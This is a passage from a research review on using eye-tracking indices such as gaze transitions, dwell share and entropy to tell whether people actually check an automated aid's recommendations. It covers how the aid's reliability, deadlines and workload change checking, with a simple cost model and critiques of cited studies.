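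The AOI around the shift plan makes matters worse because the tool highlights its suggestions in the plan as well as listing them, so some of the recorded time went to the AI's output. The AOI also includes rows for 22 nurses, most of them irrelevant to any one suggestion. A better measure would be coverage, the share of suggestions for which the planner looked at every item needed to check them. For a suggested day off, those items might be the staffing count for that shift and the forecast demand. The researcher could then compare coverage with and without explanations.

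The participants' decisions don't show whether they checked the suggestions, because a planner can accept four or five of the six after careful checks or after none. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence hardly changed either.

The eye-tracking comparison used fixation times, fixation counts and the time to the first look at each region. It did not include transitions, so it does not show whether they would have revealed more than dwell share. Transitions from each suggestion to the relevant part of the plan would have been especially informative.

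### Detecting disagreement with an AI

In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) used a large set of gaze features, including transitions, to try to predict whether people agreed with AI output. They showed 30 people captioned photographs and told them that a machine learning model had written the captions. Half of the captions had one wrong word, such as "banana" for an orange. People had no time limit and looked at each photograph and caption for 4.75 seconds on average before saying whether they agreed with the caption.

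This setup partly suits the study of verification, because the researchers recorded how gaze moved between the aid's output (the caption) and the raw data (the photograph). But the task was to judge each caption against its photograph, so people had normally checked the caption whether they agreed or disagreed with it. A model that predicts their verdict therefore detects the result of a check, not whether a person checked, and it bears on unchecked following only by analogy.

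Models predicted agreement and disagreement with a balanced accuracy of 57.0% when tested on people they had not been trained on, and 68.4% when trained separately for each person. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of agreements and the share of disagreements that a model gets right, so guessing scores 50%. Adding facial expressions from a camera made the predictions worse.

The 68.4% is probably too high. For each person, the researchers tried three sets of features and three time windows, and kept whichever of the nine combinations scored highest. With about 136 trials per person, each score has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the highest of nine tends to be inflated by chance. Each person's best combination scored significantly higher than the average of the other eight, but this test was biased towards finding a difference because the highest of nine scores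 can't be below the average of the rest. Using the same combination for everyone gave average scores between 61.6% and 63.1%, depending on the combination. Even these figures may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the feature sets using the same data.

Across all the data, the number of transitions did not differ significantly between agreement and disagreement. Only four features did: total fixation time, fixation time on the photograph, and the length and duration of the path that the eyes followed. When the researchers analysed each person separately, the number of transitions differed significantly for at least one person in each of the two groups who saw different captions, but only seven of the 30 people had any feature that differed significantly.

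Mohamed Selim and colleagues think transitions may add information because they correlate only weakly with the other features, but the accuracy figures show no benefit. One of the three feature sets contained the number of transitions and nine other features, while another contained only the four features above. The personal models averaged 61.6% accuracy with either set when they used whole recordings. The two sets' results were also within 0.2 points of each other for the last 11 seconds and for the last 3 seconds of each trial.

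This doesn't compare transitions directly with dwell share, because the two sets differ in several other features and the surviving measures are absolute viewing times rather than shares. Neither set tests transitions alone, so their claimed advantage remains untested here too, though what evidence there is doesn't favour them.

The same recordings could be used to test verification more directly. People judged 88.6% of the captions correctly on average, so they sometimes agreed with a caption that contained a wrong word. Mohamed Selim and colleagues have made their processed data public, so other researchers could compare the wrong captions that people accepted with those they caught, and ask whether visits to the relevant part of the photograph, moves between caption and photograph, or dwell share best separates the two groups. The labels would come from people's answers rather than their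 gaze, so the test would not be circular. It would still miss any correct caption that someone accepted without looking properly.

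## How do the indices change with the reliability of the aid?

People tend to look less at the raw data when an aid is more reliable, and more when it is prone to missing things. When a recommendation is wrong, they often look longer at the evidence for it. Nearly all of these findings come from viewing times and fixation counts, so most claims about how transitions change are still predictions.

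"Reliability" can mean an aid's long-run rate of correct outputs, the kind of error it makes, or whether the current recommendation is correct. These affect gaze in different ways. People can learn from instructions or experience that an aid is right 84% of the time, or that it raises many false alarms, and decide in advance how much to check. But they can't know that a particular recommendation is wrong until they see some sign of the error. If people look longer at the evidence when the advice is wrong, this is usually because they had already started checking and found something that didn't fit.

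### When is a check worth its cost?

The simple rule that checking pays when pL > c assumes that a check always catches an error. Real checks sometimes fail. Let r be the aid's reliability, so that 1 − r is the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from following a wrong recommendation, and c the cost of a check. Checking then pays when

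(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 3 seconds and finds nine errors out of ten, and acting on a wrong recommendation costs 20 seconds. If the aid is right 60% of the time, a check saves 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2 seconds on average, more than twice its cost. If the aid is right 90% of the time, a check saves only 1.8 seconds and isn't worth making. The break-even reliability is

r = 1 − c ÷ (d × L) = 1 − 3 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83

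A person who cross-checks less often with an aid that is 90% reliable than with one that is 60% reliable may be using their time well, so a lower cross-check rate at high reliability is not in itself evidence of overreliance.

The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong recommendation wastes 200 seconds instead of 20, checking is worthwhile up to a reliability of 98%. If the loss stays at 20 seconds but a check finds only half of the errors, checking is worthwhile only up to 70%. Anything that makes a check more burdensome, such as time pressure, also lowers the break-even point.

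Average checking will fall gradually as reliability rises, because people differ in how quickly they check, how much they mind errors and how reliable they think the aid is. The inequality, by contrast, implies that each person should check everything below the break-even point and nothing above it. Reliability is also hard to judge from a few cases. If an aid is right 84% of the time, about one new user in six (17%) would see no errors in the first ten recommendations. A user who then stops checking may never find out how often the aid fails. Early checks are therefore worth more than the inequality suggests, because they also help the user estimate r.

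The inequality compares only two options, following the recommendation and checking it. With a very poor aid, a person can also ignore the recommendation and do the work alone. Cross-checks may then be most common at intermediate reliability and rare when the aid is very good or very bad.

### False alarms and misses

An alarm gives information even when it is silent, because silence implies that nothing is wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, therefore define the reliability of an alert system as the number of correct alerts and correct silences divided by the number of all cases. Reliability can be high by this definition even when most alerts are false. For example, if there are failures in 10 of 1,000 periods of work, and an alarm sounds in all 10 but also in 40 periods without a failure, its reliability is 96%, but 80% of its alerts are false.

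The probability in the inequality should be the chance of an error given what the aid is indicating at that moment. With the values used above, a reliability of 96% would mean that checking takes more time than it saves on average. But after an alert, the chance of an error is 80%, and a check saves 14.4 seconds on average. When the aid is silent, the chance of an error is zero.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) varied the kind of error while keeping overall reliability the same. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched a camera image for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts, and another had auditory alerts that were always right. The other two had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these aids gave three false alarms and missed one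 of ten failures, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots whether their alerts were perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

The study is directly relevant to checking because the gauges show raw data. But the alerts were sounds, so gaze could not move between the aid's output and the gauges. The researchers measured the share of dwell time on the gauges during quiet periods, when the pilots had no target to inspect, and the delay before the first look at the gauges during busy periods.

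| Alerts | Dwell share on gauges | Delay to first look | Failures caught in busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s | 92% |
| Always right | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% |

For pilots without alerts, the delay runs from the failure itself. For the others it runs from the alert.

Wickens and colleagues explain the pattern using Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance. Here, reliance means assuming all is well when the alarm is silent, and compliance means responding promptly when it sounds. Misses reduce reliance, so pilots with the miss-prone aid kept watching the gauges even when there was no alert. False alarms reduce compliance, and pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to look at the gauges after an alert as pilots with the perfect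 or miss-prone aid.

The two imperfect aids were both 60% reliable overall, so a researcher could not have predicted either difference from that figure alone. Relying on one measure would also be misleading, because the miss-prone aid had the larger effect on dwell share but no effect on the delay after an alert.

The false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure, yet pilots using it spent about twice as much of their time looking at the gauges in quiet periods as pilots using the perfect aid. The researchers suggest that false alarms led to general distrust. Alternatively, the single miss, or the warning that the aid was imperfect, may have been enough to keep the pilots watching.

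The differences in dwell share warrant some caution. The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered 30 pilots, or seven to eight per group. The comparison between the two imperfect aids gives p = 0.03 in a one-sided test, but would give about 0.06 in a two-sided test. The shares for the four display regions also total between 104% and 111%, although the three main regions alone total about 100%. The evidence for differences in delay is stronger, with p = 0.004 across the four groups.

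Wickens and colleagues also estimate that false alarms made pilots spend an extra 7.5 seconds examining the gauges before responding to an alert. Compared with the perfect aid, pilots responded about 19 seconds later but first looked at the gauges only 11.5 seconds later, and the researchers attribute the difference to checking. A verification index should detect such extra checking, but the averages don't seem to cover the same failures. Pilots without alerts responded after about 11 seconds on average, yet first looked at the gauges after 19. Perhaps the response times leave out failures that the pilots never reported, while the times to first look include them. If so, subtracting one from the other doesn't give the time spent checking.

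Stationary gaze entropy would have reflected the differences in dwell share on this display. Calculated from the published averages for the camera image, the map and the gauges, it is 1.23 bits with perfect alerts, 1.35 with mostly false alarms, 1.41 with no alerts and 1.50 with mostly misses. The conditions rank in the same order by dwell share on the gauges. People looked at the gauges the least of the three regions, so spending more time on them spread gaze more evenly. On a display where people already spend most of their time on the raw data, more checking would lower the entropy.

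### Optional checks at 67% and 84%

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people choose whether to open the raw data. A simulated system classifies satellite data as showing troop movement or not, and two new classifications appear every 30 seconds. The operator can click to review a classification, which opens a screen with the recommendation, a visual image, a thermal image, further satellite data and the system's stated confidence. Meanwhile, the operator chooses places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

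Twelve people used four versions of the system on four different days. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two were right 84% of the time, but the researchers did not tell participants these figures. With the illustrative values above, a check would save 5.9 seconds at 67% and 2.9 seconds at 84%, so a 3-second check would be worthwhile at 67% but not quite at 84%. Nobody has measured these times for the satellite task, but the example shows that a change in reliability of this size can be enough to make skipping a check sensible.

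The instructions also made checking less useful. The researchers told participants that the system had information they could not see, so it might be right even when the images seemed to contradict its classification. A careful review therefore could not always show whether the classification was correct. This lowers d in the inequality, which gives people less reason to review at either level of reliability.

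The researchers recorded eye movements between regions of the screen at two levels of system reliability. But they used the recordings to predict trust, which participants rated every 45 seconds, rather than to compare checking at the two levels. The eye measures were among 680 possible features, which also included heart, breathing, skin and brain recordings, clicks and personal background. The model fitted to all the data kept 279 predictors. It doesn't show whether people looked back and forth less when the system was more reliable.

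Because review is optional, that comparison can also mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that a person reviews 80 of 100 classifications at 67% reliability and makes four moves between the recommendation and the images each time. At 84%, they review only the 40 most doubtful classifications but make five moves each time. The number of moves per classification falls from 3.2 to 2.0, while the number per review rises from four to five. A researcher who analysed only the review screen would conclude that people check a more reliable system more. Moves per review are likely to rise in this way whenever people save their checks for difficult cases.

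### Looking less with practice

People can come to look less at a task even if the reliability of the aid supporting it stays the same. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task and a monitoring task over three sessions, with a signalling system that was 70% reliable supporting the monitoring. Over time, people looked less at the monitoring task and their trust in the system's performance grew, but their trust in how it worked and in its purpose did not. The same pattern appeared whether the researchers described the system as automation or as autonomy.

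Sato and colleagues suggest repeated experience can help people match their trust to what the system can do. But people might also look less because they have learned to read the display faster or decided to put more effort into tracking. With the illustrative values above, checking is worthwhile at 70% reliability, so dropping checks would be a mistake, though it would be sensible if looking away disrupted tracking enough.

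In the alarm experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, by contrast, students with the least reliable alarm spent a growing share of their time on the monitoring task. Experience can therefore increase or decrease looking, perhaps depending on what people learn about the aid.

If everyone in an experiment works with a 60% reliable aid in the first session and a 90% reliable aid in the second, fewer looks in the second session could be due to the better aid or to practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the order or by giving each group only one level of reliability.

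### Does more trust mean less looking?

Researchers often assume that people who trust an aid more look at it less. This is plausible for monitoring tasks but less useful as a general rule for interpreting gaze. Sato and colleagues refer to earlier findings from such tasks of a negative correlation between trust and visual attention, and Wang and colleagues cite a study by Gold in which people with higher trust ratings monitored less often.

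One difficulty is that "looking" can refer to the raw data or to the aid's output. Someone who trusts an aid may look less at the gauges but more at the recommendation, because they get the answer there. In the puzzle experiment by Cao and Huang, people who spent a larger share of their time on the AI's suggestion also reported relying on it more. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this share did not seem to correlate with how much people said they trusted the AI. In their own study of intensive-care physicians, they found no correlation between how often physicians looked at the AI's explanations and how useful the physicians rated them.

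Opposite trends over time are also weak evidence that trust reduces looking. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, trust rose and looking fell over three sessions, but anything that changes steadily with practice would show a similar relation. A stronger test would ask whether looking fell most in the people whose trust rose most. Even then, looking could be affecting trust, because a person who checks an aid has reason to trust it more if it keeps being right and less if it makes errors.

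Reliability can also affect trust and looking separately. A person who knows that an aid is right 99% of the time may rate it as trustworthy and may also skip checks because they take more effort than they save. Trust and looking would then be correlated even if trust did not influence where the person looks.

A low rate of looking also doesn't show that someone trusts an aid too much. Wang and colleagues define trust as calibrated when it matches the aid's real capability. They had ten people judge alerts from systems set to 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliability, told them the level before each session, and trained a model to detect trust that was too high or too low. The most important features included the duration of fixations, the duration of the jumps between them, and the ratio of the two. These features don't record which region a person looked at, so they can't show whether the person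 compared an alert with the map behind it.

The relation between gaze and trust may also differ from person to person. The model by Rindfuss and colleagues explained 64% of the variation in trust ratings on new trials when its training data included other trials by the same people. Its predictions were worse for people who were not in the training data. The researchers also warn that measures of how people divide their attention depend on workload, so people who look at the aid less do not necessarily trust it more.

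### When the recommendation on the screen is wrong

In a pharmacy experiment, pharmacists looked longer at the evidence when the AI's advice was wrong. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues had 30 pharmacists compare a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image of the correct medicine. Each pharmacist did 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. The AI displayed a plot showing whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. Half the pharmacists also saw a histogram of how certain the AI was. The advice was right in 79% of cases.

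The two images are the raw data, so the time pharmacists spent viewing them relates directly to verification. The median viewing time on the photograph was 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. For the reference image, the medians were 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated trials as independent even though each pharmacist contributed many of them.

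The photographs, rather than the advice, may have caused the extra looking. The errors came from a real image-recognition model, and the researchers included more of them than would normally occur. Photographs that a model gets wrong may also be difficult for people, in which case pharmacists would have looked at them longer even without advice. The trials without AI can't rule this out, because they used different medicines. Researchers could test it by showing the same photographs to other pharmacists without the AI's plot.

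Tsai and colleagues did not count transitions, but their fixation counts give an upper limit. Pharmacists who saw only the plot fixated on it an average of 1.9 times per trial. Each visit to the plot includes at least one fixation and at most one move in and one move out, so gaze moved between the plot and the images at most 3.8 times per trial on average, and often less. A cross-check rate leaves out moves between the two images, which may have been more important because pharmacists compare the images to check whether the medicine is right.

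Pharmacists who saw the histogram also looked at the photograph for longer (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 for those who saw only the plot). The study reports that this happened mainly when the advice was wrong. The histogram also helped them resist advice to approve a wrongly filled bottle. An uncertainty display gives people information about each recommendation, so they can save their longer checks for the cases most likely to be wrong. If it works as intended, the average number of checks could stay the same while people catch more errors.

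Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) controlled better for difficulty in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, a fact-checking experiment. They asked 54 people to judge 12 claims as true or false using written evidence. Each person saw four claims without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers wrote both correct and incorrect advice for every claim, matched in length and format, so the difference between conditions doesn't depend on which claims an AI gets wrong.

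People made more fixations on the claim and its evidence when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct. They also took longest to turn to the rating questions when the advice was incorrect. A single AOI covered both the claim and the evidence, so some of the additional fixations may have been on the claim. The study also counted saccades within each AOI, but these are not transitions between the advice and the evidence.

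Incorrect advice did not make people less accurate. They judged 82% of claims correctly with it, 77% with correct advice and 78% with none, differences that were not significant. This fits with people having checked the advice, but the experiment encouraged checking because the researchers asked after each claim with advice whether the AI had been right, and half of the advice was wrong, no better than guessing on a true-or-false question. People might check much less if the AI were nearly always right and nobody asked them whether it was.

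Sun and colleagues also report that gaze predicted whether a person's judgement was correct with about 79% accuracy. A model that always guessed "correct" would do just as well, because people were right about 79% of the time. The models using only eye-tracking data scored between 0.49 and 0.62 across all claims, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra fixations therefore show that people treated wrong advice differently on average, but gaze was a poor predictor of whose judgement would be right.

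In the intensive-care simulation, by contrast, unsafe advice drew more fixations to the AI screen but not significantly more to the clinical data. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra fixations almost entirely to the recommendation itself, rather than to the four explanations beside it. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. If these are averages per explanation, the four together account for about 76 of the 258 additional fixations, which is less than a third but not negligible.

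Festor and colleagues also found that physicians were more likely to want a second opinion from a colleague after an unsafe recommendation (57%) than after a safe one (36%). Asking a colleague can be a good way to check advice, and no gaze index would record it.

These results may differ because of when people saw the evidence. The physicians already had a dose of their own to compare with the recommendation, whereas the pharmacists and fact-checkers saw the advice and the evidence at the same time, and many had to look at the evidence to discover that the advice was wrong. The studies also differ in other ways, including the number of participants and how extreme the errors were, so this explanation still needs testing.

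### Predictions for transitions

*When automation fails*, by Stasch and Mack, varied reliability and measured gaze transitions, but between tasks rather than between a recommendation and its evidence. Forty-eight people did four flight-like tasks at once. One of these, a tracking task, was automated all the time, automated with failures half of the time, or not automated at all. Stasch and Mack counted switches of gaze between tasks and calculated how predictable the switches were. They report that reliability affected various eye-tracking measures.

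This applies to verification only by analogy, because the automation carried out a task and did not recommend anything. Participants also received a score that rewarded frequent task switching in some conditions and infrequent switching in others, so the number of transitions partly reflected the scoring.

The cost model and the findings on viewing time suggest how transitions between a recommendation and its raw data would change with the aid's reliability. All entries in this table are predictions for an aid that displays its output on screen.

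| Change in the aid | Moves between the recommendation and the data | Looks at the data when there is no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher long-run reliability | Fewer per recommendation, once checking no longer pays | Fewer |
| More false alarms | Later after each alert, but with more return loops once the person looks | Little change, unless people come to distrust the aid in general |
| More misses | Little change after an alert | More, mostly coming from other tasks |
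| Wrong recommendation | More, if the person has begun to check and has not already seen the evidence | Not applicable |

A count of direct gaze transitions between the aid's output and the data would leave out most of the effect of misses. A person who doesn't trust the aid to catch every problem will look from another task straight to the gauges, without first looking at an alarm display that shows nothing. Researchers studying a miss-prone aid should therefore count all visits to the data, and separately report the visits that follow an alert.

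Under the model, gaze transition entropy can rise and then fall as people check less and less. Two studies could therefore find opposite effects of reliability on entropy just because one compared a poor aid with a fair one and the other compared a fair aid with a good one.

Long-run reliability should also influence how people react to a wrong recommendation. Let q be the share of recommendations that a person checks, and let e be the extra time they spend on the evidence once they find a conflict. The average extra looking when the advice is wrong is then

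q × d × e

If a person checks 90% of recommendations, finds nine in ten of the errors among those they check, and spends 5 extra seconds on each conflict, a wrong recommendation adds about 4 seconds of looking on average. If the same person checks only 20% of the recommendations from a more reliable aid, it adds 0.9 seconds. The less people check, the less their gaze would differ between right and wrong advice.

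The experiments on wrong advice can't test this prediction because none of them also varied the aid's long-run reliability. Their aids were right in 50%, 67% and 79% of cases, but the tasks differed too much to compare results across experiments. Testing the prediction with a very reliable aid would also require very long sessions or many participants. An aid that is right 99% of the time makes only one error per hundred recommendations on average, so researchers would have few chances to observe how people look at the evidence when the aid is wrong.

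## How do the indices change when the task speeds up or the workload rises?

People under time pressure tend to look at less of the evidence before they decide, but not every index falls. Cross-checks per minute can rise while cross-checks per recommendation fall. Transition entropy can rise or fall, depending largely on where on the display the extra work appears.

### Pressure and the value of a check

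Researchers can put people under pressure by giving each decision a deadline, sending more recommendations or alarms per minute, or making another task harder. The last method takes attention away from the aid without changing how often recommendations come or how soon the person has to answer them.

All three can make a check less worthwhile. In the checking model, a 3-second check that finds nine errors out of ten, with 20 seconds lost for each wrong recommendation followed, pays as long as the aid's reliability is below 0.83. Suppose pressure doubles the cost of a check to 6 seconds, because each second spent on the data now also delays other work. The break-even reliability becomes

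r = 1 − 6 ÷ (0.9 × 20) ≈ 0.67

A person using an aid that is right 75% of the time should check its recommendations when the pace is slow and stop checking them when the pace is fast.

A harder second task mainly increases how much a check disrupts that task. If someone is steering with a joystick, for example, the steering error grows while they look at a gauge. A deadline can also make checks less effective, which lowers the break-even point even if each check is no more disruptive than before. If reading the recommendation and responding take 3 of the 5 seconds available, there is no time for a 3-second check, however unreliable the aid is.

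Checking less under pressure can be a sensible response to the pace of the task. The errors that get through still matter, but the way to reduce them may be to slow the task rather than to change how people check.

### A deadline for each decision

A luggage-screening experiment measured how a deadline affects the way people inspect raw data. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 people look for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. For half of the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time first displayed a green circle for "no threat" or a red one for "threat". Each X-ray appeared in full for a fifth of a second. After that, people could see only about 6% of it at a time, through a window that they moved with the mouse. The computer recorded how much of the image they uncovered, much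 as AutoCAMS recorded which gauges students opened.

People with 5 seconds uncovered 14.7% of the image per second on average, compared with 11.3% for people with 10 seconds. Uncovering the image faster did not necessarily mean inspecting more of it. Rieger and colleagues report that when a bag contained no weapon, people under the tighter deadline gave up sooner and had seen less of the image. The evidence for this is indirect. Averaged over all bags, the amount uncovered did not differ significantly between the deadlines. But people usually uncover more of the image when there is no weapon than when there is one, and this difference shrank from 22.7 percentage points with 10 seconds to 16.8 with 5.

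Accuracy fell from 90.4% with a 10-second time limit to 83.7% with a 5-second limit, mostly because people missed more weapons. Some of these misses may be due to the scoring, which counted running out of time as a "no weapon" answer.

The deadline also seems to have affected where people searched. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, there was no difference. Searching the most likely places first is efficient when time is short, but it leaves the unlikely places unchecked. Researchers measuring coverage under a deadline should report it separately for each piece of evidence, because an average can hide an item that hurried people almost always skip.

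Rieger and Manzey (2020) note that people with a decision aid often perform worse than the aid would alone. Time pressure might change this by making them rely on the aid more. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

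Better decisions don't imply better checking, though. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 85%. Copying every recommendation gives 95% accuracy, while overruling the aid whenever the two disagree gives 85%. If a deadline pushes people from overruling to copying, their accuracy rises even though they no longer verify the recommendations.

In the luggage experiment, the deadline did not make people depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines and that their aid was only moderately reliable. People were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had little reason to rely on it more, even when rushed.

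The experiment can't show whether people checked the aid's worst errors less under the deadline, because each person saw only two cases in which the aid reported a weapon as absent when it was present. Counting gaze transitions would not have helped. The aid's answer stayed on screen as a coloured frame around the X-ray, so the recommendation and the evidence were in the same place and there were few gaze shifts between them to count.

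### Short trials and entropy

In the picture-comparison experiment by Wollstadt and colleagues, ten people looked for the one difference between two photographs, with either unlimited time or a 9-second limit. Accelerating tones signalled the approaching limit. Under the limit, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% and average search time fell from 17.0 to 4.8 seconds. The task involved no automated recommendation, so the results apply to checking one only by analogy.

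Active information storage (AIS), which measures how well past fixations predict the next one, fell significantly under the time limit in nine of the ten people. Part of the fall came from a less even spread of fixations over the areas of interest, since the entropy of single fixations fell in all ten. AIS divided by that entropy still fell in eight.

Wollstadt and colleagues do not report whether GTE rose or fell. They write that less predictable gaze under pressure fits most earlier studies, in which GTE rose with difficulty, but this doesn't show that GTE rose in their own study. If each fixation depends only on the previous one, GTE equals the entropy of single fixations minus AIS. Both fell, so GTE could have risen or fallen.

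They also tested how well each measure identified the condition a trial came from. The better of their two classifiers was right for 73.7% of trials using AIS and 68.7% using GTE. Guessing would have been right for 67.3%, so GTE was barely better. This may be partly because GTE ignores everything before the last fixation, and earlier fixations often mattered in this experiment. The difference between the measures was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the published statistics match a test on 50 scores obtained by dividing the same trials in different ways. Those scores are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

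AIS may also have fallen because fewer trials reached the final phase of the search, rather than because the search itself became less orderly. The researchers expected people to end each search by zooming in on the difference and validating it. This involves looking back and forth between two matching spots, a predictable pattern that should raise AIS. People found the difference in every trial without a limit, compared with 65% of the trials with one.

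Wollstadt and colleagues cut the trials to the same number of fixations because shorter recordings make estimated entropy too low. Suppose someone receives 20 recommendations in each condition on a display with four AOIs, and makes six transitions per recommendation without a deadline and two with one. Pooling gives 120 transitions without the deadline and 40 with it. With merged visits, estimated GTE would be about 0.05 bits too low without the deadline and 0.14 bits too low with it. Gaze would therefore seem about 0.1 bits more predictable under the deadline even if the pattern of transitions were the same.

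Researchers who cut the recordings must choose which part to keep. Wollstadt's group discarded fixations from the start of each trial, so for the longer trials they analysed the end of the search. Researchers studying recommendations could keep the first two transitions after each recommendation in both conditions. This would compare the same stage of the decision, but it would not show whether the deadline prevented later checks, so they would also need to report the total number of checks per recommendation.

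### More recommendations per minute

When recommendations arrive faster, people can make more cross-checks per minute while checking a smaller share of the recommendations. Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to read and act on a recommendation and 3 more to check it. Each check involves one gaze shift to the data and one back. The operator acts on every recommendation and uses any remaining time for checks.

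| Recommendations per minute | Share checked | Moves per minute | Moves per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 83% | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 33% | 6.7 | 0.7 |

As the pace rises from four recommendations a minute to eight, the number of gaze moves per minute goes up by two-thirds, although the operator has started to let some recommendations through unchecked. At ten recommendations a minute, the number of moves per minute is only 17% lower than at four, but two-thirds of the recommendations go unchecked. A researcher studying pace should therefore use moves per recommendation, or the share of recommendations checked, and treat moves per minute as a measure of how busy the eyes are.

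Other measures of scanning can also diverge when events become more frequent. Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation*, had 21 students supervise up to 16 simulated drones, and analysed the 16 students whose recordings were good enough. Their main task was to press a button when a target appeared in an active video feed. Every 20 seconds they also had a smaller task, such as stopping a fuel leak or answering a chat message. Each student completed four 15-minute scenarios: one with three to five active feeds, one with 13 to 16, and two in which the number rose and fell, either gradually or suddenly. The students had no automated aid, so this study too relates only by analogy to checking automated recommendations.

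Students answered correctly for 83.5% of targets when few feeds were active, compared with 58.2% when many were. Both SGE and GTE were highest with few active feeds, but the rate of transitions was lower then than in the two scenarios with changing load. Moacdieh and colleagues suggest that students with little to do let their eyes wander over the display, while busier students moved their gaze between areas in a more planned way. Whether the load rose suddenly or gradually made no significant difference.

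The researchers also used whole panels, such as the map or the block of video feeds, as AOIs for the entropy measures, but divided the screen into 400 small cells for the transition rate. A look from one video feed to the next counted as a transition between cells but stayed inside the same panel. The transition rate could therefore rise just because students scanned more feeds, even if they moved between panels less often. Similarly, a busy person using an aid may make more transitions overall but return to the recommendation less often if the raw data consist of many small AOIs.

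### Harder work next to the aid

Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, found that two kinds of workload changed entropy in opposite directions in the same experiment. They reanalysed recordings from a study of 40 students, one of whom was excluded for making too many errors. The students did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting target inside a square with a joystick, watching four gauges for malfunctions, and retuning a radio when a spoken message told them to. An alarm system that was 70% reliable helped with the gauges. In each session, 12 of its 40 warnings were false, but it missed no malfunctions.

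Each student worked for 20 minutes with a slowly moving target and 20 minutes with one that moved at twice the frequency. Some students received four radio messages per session and the others received 16.

| Condition | GTE (bits) | SGE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tracking | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Hard tracking | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 4 messages | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 16 messages | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The evidence for an effect is stronger for tracking difficulty than for the number of messages. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. For gaze transition entropy (GTE), it was about a million for tracking difficulty and about nine for the number of messages.

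The identical SGE means are probably correct, although they look like a copying error. The F values differ widely (73.94 for the tracking tasks and 11.44 for the messages), as expected, because every student did both tracking tasks, whereas the message comparison was between different students. If the two differences in SGE are equal, these F values imply a generalised eta squared of 0.21 for both comparisons, which is the value Cui and colleagues report for each. Because both comparisons divide up the same recordings, equal differences also imply practically equal means.

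The opposite effects make sense given where the extra work was. The students looked mostly at the tracking task, and when it became harder, they looked at it even more. This made the spread of gaze over the three tasks less equal and lowered SGE. Extra messages drew gaze to the radio panel, which made the spread more equal and raised SGE. The shift need not have been large. If 86% of gaze went to tracking and the rest was divided equally between the other two tasks, SGE would be 0.72 bits, compared with about 0.57 bits if 90% went to tracking. The same explanation may apply to the drone experiment, where all the extra work was in the panel of video feeds.

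GTE probably depends as much on the length of visits as on their order. Cui and colleagues found that students were less likely to look away from the tracking task when it was hard. If consecutive points on the same task are merged into one visit, the probability of leaving a task is always 1, so their matrices must include moves from a task to itself. GTE then falls when people stay longer in one place. Suppose GTE calculated from merged visits stays at 0.5 bits while the average visit grows from 30 recorded points to 38. With the repeated points included, GTE falls from 0.23 to 0.19 bits, the same as the published difference. Harder tracking could therefore have produced the whole effect by making students look away less often, without making their choice of where to look next any more predictable.

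Cui and colleagues had expected interruptions to lower entropy, but it rose. They suggest that students who received many messages began to scan the radio panel in anticipation. They think it less likely that students just looked there whenever a message came, since 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each should hardly affect a 20-minute session. But those messages add up to 6 minutes, or 30% of the session. They also argue that looks in response to a message are predictable and would lower GTE. Someone who hears the message could predict these looks, but GTE is calculated only from where gaze was before, so they appear random in the calculation. Recalculating both measures without the 30 seconds after each message would help to separate the two explanations.

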